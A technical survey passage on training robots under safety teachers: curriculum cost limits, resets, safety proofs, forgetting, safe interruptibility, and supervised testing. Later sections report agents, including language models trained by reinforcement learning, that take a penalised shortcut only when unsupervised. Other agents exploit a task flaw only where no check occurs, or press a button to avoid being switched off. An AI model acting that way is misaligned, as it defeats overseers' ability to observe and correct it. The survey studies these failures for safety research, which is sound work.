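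Suppose the limit is 25, the final limit is 5 and the student has settled at a cost of 15 with 500 episodes left. The new limit is 14.98. The teacher skips the limits between 25 and 15, which the student already meets, and then requires only a very small improvement. But because the teacher pauses between changes, the limit may still be above 5 when training ends unless the student's cost falls faster than the teacher requires.

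In the map with the dry route, both kinds of student trained by the dynamic teacher learned to go around the river. The noise gives a student stuck in the river a chance to leave it, but the student isn't guaranteed to find the dry route in a larger world.

### How much cost a schedule allows

With CPO, the designer can estimate in advance how much cost a fixed schedule permits. Each new policy's expected cost is at most the current limit plus an error term, because CPO only estimates the cost of a policy before adopting it. For a linear schedule over $B$ episodes, with one update per episode, Shperberg and colleagues add these up:

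$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} J_C(\pi_b) \;\le\; \frac{B\,(\kappa_{\text{start}}+\kappa_{\text{final}})}{2} + \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_b}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ limits the size of each update, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_b$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action makes in any state. If the limit falls linearly from 25 to 5 over 1,000 episodes, the first part of the bound is 15,000, which is 10,000 more than training at the strict limit throughout would allow. The exponential schedule allows about 13,400 and the cosine schedule about 17,700. A designer who can accept a total of 10,000 could use a linear schedule that starts at 15.

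These figures leave out the error term, which can be much larger. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_b = 0.1$, it is 140 per episode, or 140,000 over all of training. The sum is therefore more useful for comparing schedules than for guaranteeing that damage to a robot will stay below a given limit.

### Results in Safety Gym

Shperberg and colleagues tested CLiC in Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to drive to a goal, push a box to a goal or press the right button, in the most crowded version of each task. Each step on which the robot did something unsafe, such as entering a dangerous area or hitting an object, had a cost of 1. Each student trained for 9.5 million steps and then spent another 500,000 under the final limit. The experiments used five students for every combination of task, algorithm and schedule.

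Every schedule gave a higher return than training at the final limit throughout, in all three tasks:

| Schedule | Gain in return with PPO-Lagrangian | Gain in return with CPO | Extra cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% | Lowest |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% | Between exponential and cosine |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% | Highest |
| Dynamic teacher | 40–900% | 15–80% | Similar to linear |

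A gain of 900% means ten times the return, and it is probably that large because some students learned little at the strict limit. The dynamic teacher had the highest return in every task, with about the same extra cost as the linear schedule.

CLiC can help a student find a better policy, but whether that policy stays within the final safety limit depends on the learning algorithm. Students trained with PPO-Lagrangian kept to the limit with or without a curriculum, while those trained with CPO exceeded it either way, even though CPO is the algorithm with the theoretical bound.

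The gains may also be smaller elsewhere. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot to follow speed commands under several cost limits. With fixed limits, the robot achieved a reward of 0.85 on a scale adjusted for episode length. With limits that started high and tightened on a preset schedule, it achieved 0.86, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its reward was high while the limits were loose, then dropped as they tightened.

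Their own method tries to prevent this drop by alternating between two problems. First the student maximises its reward within the current cost limit. Then it minimises its cost without letting the reward fall, and the cost it reaches becomes the new limit. If our robot has a return of 8 and a 20% chance of falling, and can reduce that chance to 12% without lowering its return, the next limit is 0.12. If the limit stops falling before it reaches the final limit, the algorithm tightens it anyway and accepts some loss of reward. With this method, the four-legged robot achieved 0.93 and met all its limits. In a simpler task, however, the method ended with a cost of only 1 against a limit of 25, and a lower reward than three of the four methods with fixed limits.

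### Starting below the final limit

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues change the limit in the opposite direction in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*. Their method, called Simmer, starts with a strict limit and relaxes it. It also gives the student an extra observation, the safety state, which is the part of the cost limit that it has not yet used in the current episode. Without discounting, the safety state $z_t$ starts at the limit and falls with every cost:

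$$z_0 = \kappa, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t.$$

Suppose the robot is allowed a total cost of 5 per episode for driving over rough ground, and it reaches a junction where the direct route would add 3. If it has used 1 so far, it can go straight on, but if it has used 4, it has to take the smooth detour. Its position is the same in both cases, so a policy based on position alone has to treat them alike, while one that also uses the safety state can choose correctly.

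This observation helped even without a schedule. In a task of swinging up a pendulum from one side, students with the safety state kept their average cost within the limit almost throughout training, while ordinary PPO-Lagrangian students with the same settings had trouble learning the task at all. More recently, *RBGA* (2026), a method for training robot hands, also used the remaining allowance to choose between actions, and met the cost limit sooner with no loss of reward.

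Sootla and colleagues added the schedule because they noticed that students with lower limits had smaller bursts of cost at the start of training. They suggest that a student quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, and that a strict limit reduces the cost it incurs while learning this. In six Safety Gym tasks, they raised the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. The comparison students had a limit of 25 throughout, and both groups used a Lagrangian method with a PID controller.

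The schedule reduced the cost per training step by 22% to 30%. In five of the six tasks, students with the schedule had an average cost of 17.7 to 18.3 per 1,000-step episode, close to 17.5, the average of the limits 10, 15, 20 and 25. The students therefore seem to have incurred about as much cost as the limits allowed, and the reduction seems to have come from the lower limits rather than from better exploration. The final return was slightly lower than without the schedule in three tasks, clearly lower in one (24.0 against 27.5) and higher in two.

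A preset schedule can't respond when a student struggles, so Sootla and colleagues also tried two automatic teachers on the pendulum task. One uses a feedback controller to move the limit up or down around a planned schedule. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, lower or keep the limit, and gets the highest reward for lowering it after a clear violation or raising it after a clearly safe period. In these tests, the limit applied to every episode, not just to the average. Both teachers reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit, apart from an initial burst of violations.

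Sootla and colleagues call this burst unavoidable without further assumptions about the environment. For a robot beside a stairwell, it would be a burst of falls. Sootla and colleagues also assume that the student can solve the task at every limit in the schedule. In the RiverGrid map where the student has to cross five tiles, a starting limit of three would make the crossing impossible. The student would learn to stay put, which is the best policy under that limit, and would have to unlearn it later.

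A designer who already has a cautious policy known to be safe can avoid the burst. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the robot follows its new policy while a program tracks the cost so far. If a pessimistic estimate of the total cost reaches the limit, the robot switches to the cautious policy. Under the method's assumptions, every training episode then meets the limit with high probability. A search restricted to policies that seemed safe at the beginning may never find the best one, so the method lets the robot try more policies as its model of the world improves, while the limit stays the same.

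### When a looser start makes training safer

A looser limit at the start does not always lead to more violations. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, the limit starts at the student's current cost and moves smoothly towards the final value. In a task with a simulated racing car, students with this moving limit violated the constraint in 33% of training. Without it, but with the rest of the method unchanged, violations rose to 65% and the average cost from 21 to 36.

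Their reason is that a large gap between the student's cost and the limit causes abrupt changes in the Lagrange multiplier, which worsen its oscillation. A limit that starts at the student's current cost avoids these changes without encouraging the student to take more risks than it already does. CLiC's starting limit, by contrast, may be far above the cost the student would otherwise incur.

The speed of tightening also affected how often violations occurred. Of the five speeds the researchers tried with PPO, the two slowest led to violations in 33% to 34% of training and the three fastest in 49% to 63%. With another algorithm, TRPO, the range was only 29% to 41%.

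Students also often exceed a fixed limit by a wide margin. Tomilin and colleagues found that in a task where a humanoid robot has to limit its speed, the algorithm P3O exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average over all of training. Training at the strict limit from the start, instead of using CLiC, therefore does not prevent violations.

None of these experiments compares tightening with loosening on the same task and algorithm, so the choice depends mainly on how much harm a violation does. In a simulator, tightening is worth some extra crashes because it produces better final policies. On a robot that merely wears out faster on rough ground, starting with a strict limit reduces wear but modestly lowers performance.

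### Tightening the limit as the student improves

For tasks where tightening makes sense, Tzannetos and colleagues offer a simple rule for how fast to tighten the limit. Their constraint is stricter than a CMDP's. An episode earns its reward only if its own total cost is within the limit, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. This makes learning harder, because an untrained agent that always exceeds the limit never receives any reward.

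Their teacher chooses the strictest limit at which the student still succeeds about half the time. If $V^\pi(\kappa)$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ when only episodes with a cost of at most $\kappa$ count, and $\kappa^*$ is the final limit, the training limit is

$$\kappa_t = \min\big\{\kappa \ge \kappa^* : V^{\pi_t}(\kappa) \ge \min(\beta,\, V^{\pi_t}(\infty))\big\}, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

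Suppose the robot's last ten attempts all reached the goal, with costs of 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 15. The new limit is 6, because five of the ten attempts meet it. If only three attempts had reached the goal, the teacher would set the limit at the highest cost among those three, so that all three still earned a reward. The teacher needs no extra test episodes because it uses attempts the student has already made.

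Tzannetos and colleagues prove that this kind of teacher can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed in one artificial task. The student walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each of $H$ levels. Every endpoint gives a reward, but costs increase from left to right, and only the leftmost endpoint meets the final limit. An untrained student that chooses at random reaches that endpoint with probability $2^{-H}$, so training at the final limit takes about $2^H$ attempts to get the first reward.

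In the proof, the teacher first sets the limit so that any endpoint in the left half earns a reward. About half of all attempts then succeed, and the student learns to go left at the first level. The teacher tightens the limit to the leftmost quarter, the student learns the second choice, and so on. The number of attempts grows in proportion to $H^3$. For a tree with 20 levels and a 5% error probability, the paper's formula gives about 12,400 attempts, compared with more than a million when training at the final limit from the start.

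This result depends on the costs being arranged so that a first step that earns a reward under the loose limit is also the right first step under the final one. The theorem doesn't cover cases like the RiverGrid map with the dry route, where a step into the water earns a reward under the loose limit but is wrong under the final one.

Tzannetos and colleagues tested their teacher on a tree with 12 levels and two grid worlds in which the student must reach a goal without stepping on lava. One grid world had a single task and the other had 100 different starting points and goals. The teacher gave better results under the final limit than training at that limit from the start, training without a limit, or choosing a limit at random for each episode. It worked with two learning algorithms and, in the tree, with a wide range of values for $\beta$.

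They also tested CLiC's exponential schedule with four different lengths. It did well in some tasks, but no length was reliable in all of them. The designer has to know roughly how long the student will need, whereas a teacher that follows the student's progress doesn't. These comparisons measure success after training, and the students were free to step on lava while they learned.

### Shortening a language model's reasoning

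Tzannetos and colleagues applied the same teacher to language models that solve school mathematics problems. Here the limit is on the length of the answer in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. An answer earns a reward if it is correct and within the limit. Exceeding the limit during training only wastes some computing time, so starting with a loose limit does no harm.

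They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, on two sets of problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. The final limit for each problem was between 10% and 35% of the length of the model's original answer. The table gives the share of test problems that the models answered correctly within this limit at the end of training:

| Training | SVAMP, Qwen | SVAMP, MetaMath | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, MetaMath |
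|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit follows progress | 74% | 63% | 60% | 53% |
| Exponential schedule | 55% | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| Penalty for length, no limit | 69% | 54% | 50% | 47% |
| Final limit from the start | 59% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In three of the four cases, models trained at the final limit from the start learned nothing useful, because they hardly ever produced a correct answer short enough to earn a reward. A fixed penalty for length came much closer to matching the curriculum's results, though the researchers had to strengthen it to make it competitive.

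With the curriculum, the models gradually left out steps. For a question about the price of 16 glasses, with a discount on every second one, Qwen at first wrote a list of steps and a short program, but by the end it wrote a single line of arithmetic. On SVAMP, its average answer shrank from 138 tokens to 3, which cut the response time on an Apple laptop from 7.5 seconds to 0.6. Its accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. But the same model reached 91% when it trained without a length limit, so the limit lowered its accuracy by 17 percentage points.

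## Why safety can fail when the resets are removed

If a teacher only changes the cost limit or moves the goal, a mistake beside a stairwell still ends in a fall, but a reset can prevent the fall. A robot that the teacher always resets in time therefore trains without ever falling down the stairs, then has to work where it can fall. Turchetta and colleagues prove that such a student can still be safe on its own, provided that it rarely needed rescuing. The premises of their short proof help to show where things can go wrong.

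### A guarantee for the student alone

As before, $\kappa$ is the highest probability of a fall that the original task permits, and the tolerance $\tau_i$ limits the expected number of trigger states per episode. While the teacher is present, the student also has a limit $\kappa_i$, the probability of a fall that the teacher accepts despite the resets. The result is that if

$$\tau_i + \kappa_i \le \kappa,$$

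then every policy that meets both limits under the teacher also meets the original limit without the teacher.

The proof compares one policy in two worlds, with and without the teacher:

1. Until the student enters its first trigger state, the two worlds are identical. The probability $p$ that an episode contains at least one trigger state is therefore the same in both.
2. With the teacher, the expected number of trigger states per episode is at least $p$, since each of these episodes contains at least one. A student that keeps to its tolerance therefore has $p \le \tau_i$.
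3. Without the teacher, the worst case is that every episode with a trigger state ends in a fall. A fall ends the episode, so each episode can fail only once, and these episodes add at most $p$ to the failure probability.
4. Episodes without a trigger state run the same way in both worlds. Falls in these episodes have a probability of at most $\kappa_i$.

Adding the last two steps gives

$$P(\text{fall without teacher}) \;\le\; p + \kappa_i \;\le\; \tau_i + \kappa_i \;\le\; \kappa.$$

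Step 4 matters only if the trigger states don't cover every danger. A reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper objected to the first submitted version because it allowed a student to fall without entering a trigger state. The published version covers this case through $\kappa_i$.

If the trigger states cover every danger and the robot needs a rescue in 0.5% of episodes, it will fall in at most 0.5% of episodes once the resets are removed. This holds for both soft and hard resets and for any learning algorithm, because the proof depends only on the finished policy.

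### Where the premises can fail

The student first has to find a policy that meets its limits. Turchetta and colleagues assume that its learning algorithm will find one, given enough training, but the Lagrangian method they use only approximates this. In *Frozen Lake*, the penalty for each rescue is at most 0.5 points and reaching the goal earns 6, so a student that knows only one route still gains by taking it even if it expects ten rescues. A short test may also miss the problem. A student that needs one rescue in 3% of its episodes has about a one in five chance of needing at most one in 100 test episodes, and so appearing to meet a tolerance of 0.01.

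The guarantee is also only as strict as the tolerance. The soft resets in *Frozen Lake* have a tolerance of 0.1, so a student that meets it may still fail in up to 10% of episodes without the resets. The hard reset has a tolerance of zero, which would guarantee complete safety if the student met it. But a fifth of all moves go sideways, so if every route passes close to a lake, no policy can both reach the goal and meet that tolerance.

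Step 1 of the proof holds only if the starting positions and the dynamics stay the same. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two reinforcement learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, to cross a bridge over a lava lake, then moved the bridge by one cell. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, but the programs' average returns in the changed world were −78.5 and −72.5. Some ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These programs had trained without a teacher, but a low rescue rate in the original world would not have shown that they would be safe in the changed one either.

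Episode length also affects safety. Turchetta and colleagues ended training episodes in *Lunar Lander* after 500 steps but allowed 2,000 in deployment. A well-trained student lands within 250 steps, so the longer limit probably makes little difference to most landings, but a craft that hovers has four times as many steps in which it could do something unsafe.

Finally, the student has to behave the same way with or without the teacher. A policy that depends only on the robot's position and speed does this automatically. If the robot can sense the pull of its training harness, the policy may choose different actions once the harness is off.

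### When a rescue costs less than a detour

A student can learn perfectly under resets and still be dangerous alone. Suppose our robot can pass the stairwell by a short route along the edge or by a detour that is ten steps longer, and each step costs 0.01 points. On the edge route, each attempt has a probability of 0.3 of slipping into a trigger state. The teacher then puts the robot back one step and it tries again, so the expected number of rescues is

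$$0.3 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 + \dots = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 0.43.$$

The agent loses about 0.004 points on average to repeated steps, while the detour loses it 0.10, so the edge route is clearly better if rescues carry no penalty. Without the teacher, the same policy fails in 30% of episodes if every slip ends on the stairs.

A penalty $\lambda$ for each rescue can correct this. The detour becomes the better choice when

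$$0.43\,(0.01 + \lambda) > 0.10,$$

which means a penalty above about 0.22. A hard reset has a similar effect, because the robot has to repeat all its steps from the start. Even with no penalty, the detour is better if the risky stretch is more than about 23 steps into the route. If it is closer to the start than that, a robot under hard resets will still prefer the edge.

With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot may take the edge route in $0.1/0.43$, or 23%, of its episodes. When it is alone, it then fails in 7% of episodes. This is below the 10% that the guarantee allows because some episodes include several rescues. To guarantee a failure rate below 1%, the designer would have to set the tolerance to 0.01, which would limit the edge route to 2.3% of episodes.

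These figures assume that a single policy mixes the two routes in the right proportion. Under the Lagrangian method, the robot may instead alternate between the routes as the penalty rises above and falls below 0.22. If training stops while the robot is taking the edge route, the final policy fails 30% of the time, even if the average over training met the tolerance. The proof applies only to the final policy's rescue rate.

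The *Frozen Lake* students that trained only with soft resets may have learned to take risky routes in the same way. The success rates and returns that Turchetta and colleagues report imply that, when students were alone, episodes averaged about 26 steps for those trained with the soft reset one cell from a lake and about 39 for those from the optimised curriculum. Shorter, riskier routes could explain the difference, but the first group also fell more often, which would shorten its average too.

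### No practice inside the trigger zone

When the teacher is gone, whether a slip into a trigger state ends in a fall depends on what the robot does next. The example assumed that it always falls. During training, the robot never practised what to do after a slip because the resets interrupted it. A neural network still produces an action in trigger states, but that action results from what the network learned in other states.

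Suppose a student in *Frozen Lake* has slipped into a cell with a lake on one side and safe cells on the other three. If it moves away from the lake, it cannot fall in, because a slip would only take it sideways. If it chooses a direction at random, it has a 25% chance of falling in on that move. The resets prevented the student from learning the simple lesson that it should move away from the lake.

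This lack of practice can't push the failure rate above $\tau_i + \kappa_i$, because the guarantee already allows for the worst outcome here, but it does make that outcome more likely. A wider trigger zone is safer during training if the teacher is slow, but it leaves the robot with no practice at acting for itself in more of the room, as the narrow funnel did in *Lunar Lander*.

### Forgetting dangers that no longer appear

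A student may also learn to avoid a danger and then lose that knowledge. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) designed a simple game to show this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it is highest at the right end, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the game ends. A good policy only has to move right when the player is below a single threshold and left when the player is above it.

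A deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return of each action in each state, quickly learned a good policy and stopped falling. It later collapsed into always moving right, and it kept falling off periodically for as long as training continued. The DQN also settled at a constant failure rate in the pole-balancing task.

Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Once the policy avoids the edge, states near it eventually make up almost none of the experience the network learns from. Each update for other states slightly changes the network's estimates everywhere, including at the edge, and nothing corrects the errors there. A student that stored a separate estimate for each state in a table would not have this problem, but tables are impractical for tasks with many states.

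The shortage of rescues to learn from gets worse as the student improves. The Rainbow program of Leike and colleagues learned from a memory of its latest 10,000 steps. With a memory of that size, a student that needs a rescue every 1,000 steps has about ten examples. If it improves to one rescue every 100,000 steps, its memory contains no rescues about 90% of the time.

Forgetting does little harm while the teacher is present, because the teacher rescues the student when it drifts towards the stairs, and the student learns again to avoid them. If the student keeps learning after the teacher leaves, then the next time it forgets, it will fall before it relearns. If learning stops when the teacher leaves, the student keeps whatever it remembered at that moment. The timing could matter a lot, because the probability of a catastrophic action drifted widely in one of Saunders and colleagues' *Pong*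 students.

One might expect that showing the network its old mistakes more often would be enough. Lipton and colleagues tried this, and it did no better than the ordinary DQN. What worked was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s')$ that a state $s'$ lies within a few steps of a catastrophe. Half of its training examples come from a store of dangerous states that it never discards. The DQN then learns from the target

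$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated return of action $a'$ in the next state and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. In the hill game, every student with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

A fear model has to warn the student early enough to prevent a failure. In pole balancing, a model that covered only the last five moves before a failure often didn't help, because by then the student could no longer save the pole, so the researchers extended the range to 20 moves. Even a working fear model doesn't always make a student safer. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, a fear model raised the score but left the rate of lost lives about the same.

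### Learning to count on being overridden

A safety filter replaces the robot's action without resetting the robot. How the student's learning algorithm treats the replaced action partly determines whether the student comes to depend on the filter.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* studies this problem from the opposite side, where a robot might learn to avoid human interruptions. For example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of the task, going outside is worth only about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay inside. By the same logic, if a rescue prevents a loss of reward, the situations in which it happens become more attractive to the robot.

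They call an algorithm safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. This is also what a student needs when its teacher is about to leave. Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step they move this estimate towards a target, which consists of the reward and the discounted value of the next state:

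$$\text{Q-learning:} \quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

$$\text{Sarsa:} \quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{done}}),$$

$$\text{Safe Sarsa:} \quad r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{own}}).$$

Here $a'_{\text{done}}$ is the action the robot carries out next, which may come from the filter, and $a'_{\text{own}}$ is an action drawn from the robot's own policy. Suppose the robot is beside the stairwell, where its own policy would take it over the edge but the filter always turns it away. Sarsa values this position by the filter's action, so the position looks safe. Safe Sarsa values it by the robot's own action, so it looks dangerous if the value estimate for that action reflects the fall. Q-learning values it by the best available action.

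Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. The proof requires the robot to try every action in every state again and again, which it can't do if the filter always steps in. They therefore let the probability of an interruption rise gradually towards 1. One of their schedules sets it to $1 - c'/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$-th visit to a state, where $c'$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c' = 1$, the filter would stay inactive on about 200 of the first 10,000 visits. This is acceptable if an interruption only keeps a robot out of the rain, but beside a stairwell it means up to about 200 chances to fall. A filter that always steps in would prevent those falls, but the theorem would no longer apply, and the robot might never learn where the blocked action leads.

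Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis to any rule that changes a student's actions. They compared Q-learning, both kinds of Sarsa (they use the Safe Sarsa update under the name "virtual Sarsa") and evolution strategies, which try out variations of a whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward. Two of their three tests are based on grid worlds from Leike and colleagues:

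- In the off-switch test, the route to the goal crosses a cell where a supervisor may stop the robot for the rest of the episode. The robot can prevent this by going out of its way to press a button, which it should not do.
- In the whisky test, the robot can collect a small reward by drinking whisky, but most of its later actions are then random. It should avoid the whisky.
- In the oversight test, the robot chooses between a simulated task and a real one. It can complete either task properly or exploit a flaw to earn one more point. If it chooses the real task, a supervisor first checks how its policy would behave in the simulation and makes it abort, at a cost of 3 points, if it would exploit the flaw there.

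| Algorithm | Presses the button | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the real task and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Same as Q-learning |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, where nobody checks |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well in simulation and exploits the real task |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn as if their actions always took effect, so they neither resist the off switch nor allow for the whisky's effect on their actions. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for future overrides but ignores the effect of an override on its current choice. Evolution strategies respond to everything that affects total reward, including how the policy looks to the supervisor. In the oversight test, all 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the behaviour shown in the table.

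Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides even though it is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following. It is therefore a counterexample to Leike and colleagues' suggestion that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning ignore overrides and on-policy ones do not.

A student can still learn to rely on resets. Langlois and Everitt point out that if an intervention is treated as part of how the environment responds to an action, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn to account for it, as other algorithms do. Resets in Turchetta and colleagues' method fit this description because they change the transition probabilities. Replacing their learning algorithm with Q-learning would therefore still produce a student that takes the edge route when being rescued carries no penalty.

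The same applies to some filters, depending on which action the training data record. Leike and colleagues found that Rainbow was indifferent to the off switch only if it learned from the action that the robot carried out. Thananjeyan and colleagues' *Recovery RL* instead records the action that the robot proposed. If the robot proposes a left turn towards the stairs and the recovery policy turns it right, the data pair the left turn with the good outcome of the right turn. This is accurate while the recovery policy is running, but without it the left turn leads down the stairs. Recording the proposed action made training work, but it also encourages the student to depend on the recovery policy.

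### When the student can tell that nobody is watching

All of this can happen when the student can't detect whether a teacher is present. A student that can may learn a separate policy for each case. Leike and colleagues built a test of this called the absent supervisor. A robot has to reach a goal by either a short route across a penalty tile or a longer route around it. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the robot can see whether it is there. The robot loses 30 points for crossing the tile only when the supervisor is present. The researchers also keep a hidden score that deducts the 30 points in either case, because they want the robot to always take the longer route.

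*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same test, gives the long way a value of 41 points and the unsupervised shortcut a reward of 47 and a hidden score of 17. The average results of three possible policies follow from these figures:

| Policy | Average reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the long way | 41 | 41 |
| Long way only when watched | 44 | 29 |
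| Always the shortcut | 32 | 17 |

The second policy earns the most reward, and both A2C and Rainbow learned it. The penalty was their only reason to avoid the tile, so Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test can seem unfair. The test is most relevant to dangers that only the teacher's penalties discourage, such as a robot scraping along a wall. By contrast, a fall down the stairs ends the episode, so the robot misses its reward for reaching the goal even when no one is there.

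In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the test with language models, which received the grid as text with no explanation of the rewards. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4, and the other three models showed a similar gap. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, and both figures are close to those for a policy of always taking it, so the gap does not show that the models behaved less safely when the supervisor was absent. They probably did not know that the tile was a problem.

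They then trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward. Before this training, there was no gap between the visible reward and the hidden score. Afterwards, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the third stalled. The largest model reached a reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, but training was too expensive to continue until it fully converged.

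Çağatan and Zhao explain the gap as a failure to explore. The models find the shortcut immediately and settle on it before they discover the safe route. This fits the smaller models. But a model that always took the shortcut would average at most about 32, so the largest one must often have gone the long way when the supervisor was present. Its 15-point gap is what one would expect if it took the shortcut in every unsupervised episode. Like A2C and Rainbow, it seems to have been learning to take the safe route when supervised and the shortcut when not. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. Neither a longer record of past moves nor a method that credited individual steps more precisely changed the outcome.

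*Parenting* (2019) had a much better result with a different kind of training. A student learned from human feedback, with 50 queries, in a grid where the supervisor was always present. When the researchers removed the supervisor, the student's policy was still the best one in 96 of 100 trials, and in the other four it ran into a wall. Unlike the students in the original test, it had never had an unsupervised episode in which the shortcut brought more reward, and it received no signal for actions that nobody saw. The only difference it faced was a slightly unfamiliar picture, since the supervisor's absence just removed two red bars from the sides of a small grid. Removing a harness or a robot arm would change much more of what a physical robot senses.

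## Withdrawing the teacher and testing the learner alone

Nobody should find out whether a robot is safe beside an open stairwell by removing its resets and waiting for a fall. Much of the evidence is available earlier, while the teacher is still there, because every rescue marks an episode in which the robot might have fallen without help. The results so far suggest withdrawing the teacher in five steps:

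1. Put a price on every rescue, high enough to make a safe detour the better choice.
2. Make the last stage of training as similar to deployment as possible.
3. Keep training until rescues are rare and stay rare.
4. Freeze the policy and test it with the teacher still present.
5. Remove the teacher, but keep recording how close the robot comes to the danger.

In the earlier example of the two routes, the robot preferred the detour only when the penalty exceeded 0.22 points. A designer who doesn't know this threshold can raise the penalty until the robot changes its route.

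The second step has precedents. CISR's curricula ended with the intervention closest to the original task, and CLiC's students spent their last 500,000 steps under the final cost limit. The stairwell robot should finish its training with the floors, loads, speeds and episode lengths of its real job, and with hard resets. If its trigger zone is wider than necessary, the designer can shrink the zone to the robot's stopping distance, so that the robot gets some practice near the edge while the teacher can still catch it.

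Rescues have to stay rare over time because a student that is still learning can forget a danger it had learned to avoid. An hour without rescues is therefore weak evidence that the student is safe without the teacher. Freezing the policy before the test prevents further forgetting, but the student needs a new test if it later resumes learning.

### Counting rescues instead of falls

The supervised test runs the policy as it will run in deployment, without the randomness that training added for exploration. The tester measures the share of episodes in which the robot enters at least one trigger state. Each episode can end at the first trigger, since later rescues don't affect this share. If the trigger states surround the danger and the policy can't detect the teacher, the robot will fall in at most this share of episodes in deployment.

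The tester can only estimate this share. By the same counting as for a robot that completes 1,000 test episodes without a fall, the largest true share that still has a 5% chance of producing no triggers in $n$ episodes is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At the 95% upper bound, a clean record over 300 episodes supports a failure rate below 1%, and one over 30,000 episodes supports a rate below one in 10,000. At a minute per episode, the shorter test takes five hours and the longer one takes three weeks of continuous running. A longer test can allow for a few triggers. To support the same 1% rate, it needs about 470 episodes if one contains a trigger and about 630 if two do. The tester has to fix the length in advance, because extending a test until the results look good makes it easier to pass by luck.

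Repeated attempts cause the same problem. A robot with a true trigger rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 300-episode test. If it trains more after each failure but doesn't improve, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 40%. A designer who expects up to ten attempts should require about 530 clean episodes in each, which brings the overall chance back to 5%. The same correction applies when a designer tests ten students and keeps whichever passes.

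The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose the robot enters the trigger zone in 5% of episodes but would get out by itself nine times out of ten. Its failure rate without the teacher would be 0.5%, but the test can't show this because the teacher always steps in. With a smaller trigger zone, the intervention rate comes closer to the real failure rate.

The test's conditions limit what it can detect. It can't reveal a second stairwell that the designer forgot to surround with trigger states, or show how the robot behaves on a floor polished after the test. It is also unreliable if the robot can sense its harness. A partial check for this is to replace the harness signal in recorded sensor readings with the one a free robot would receive, and see whether the policy chooses different actions.

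### Interventions that always leave a way out

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed a method called SAILR for students that will have to work alone. It needs a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking, that is likely to keep the robot safe from its starting position. The backup policy doesn't have to be any good at the task. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the backup policy. The teacher steps in when

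$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

which means that the student's action is riskier than the backup policy's choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. The difference $\bar A$ is the "advantage" in the paper's title.

Suppose that at some spot the risk is 2% for braking, 1% for turning away and 30% for driving on. With a threshold of 0.05, the teacher blocks only driving on. On a patch of ice, even braking might have a risk of 40%. A rule that blocks every action with a risk above 5% would then block everything, while SAILR still permits any action with a risk up to 45%.

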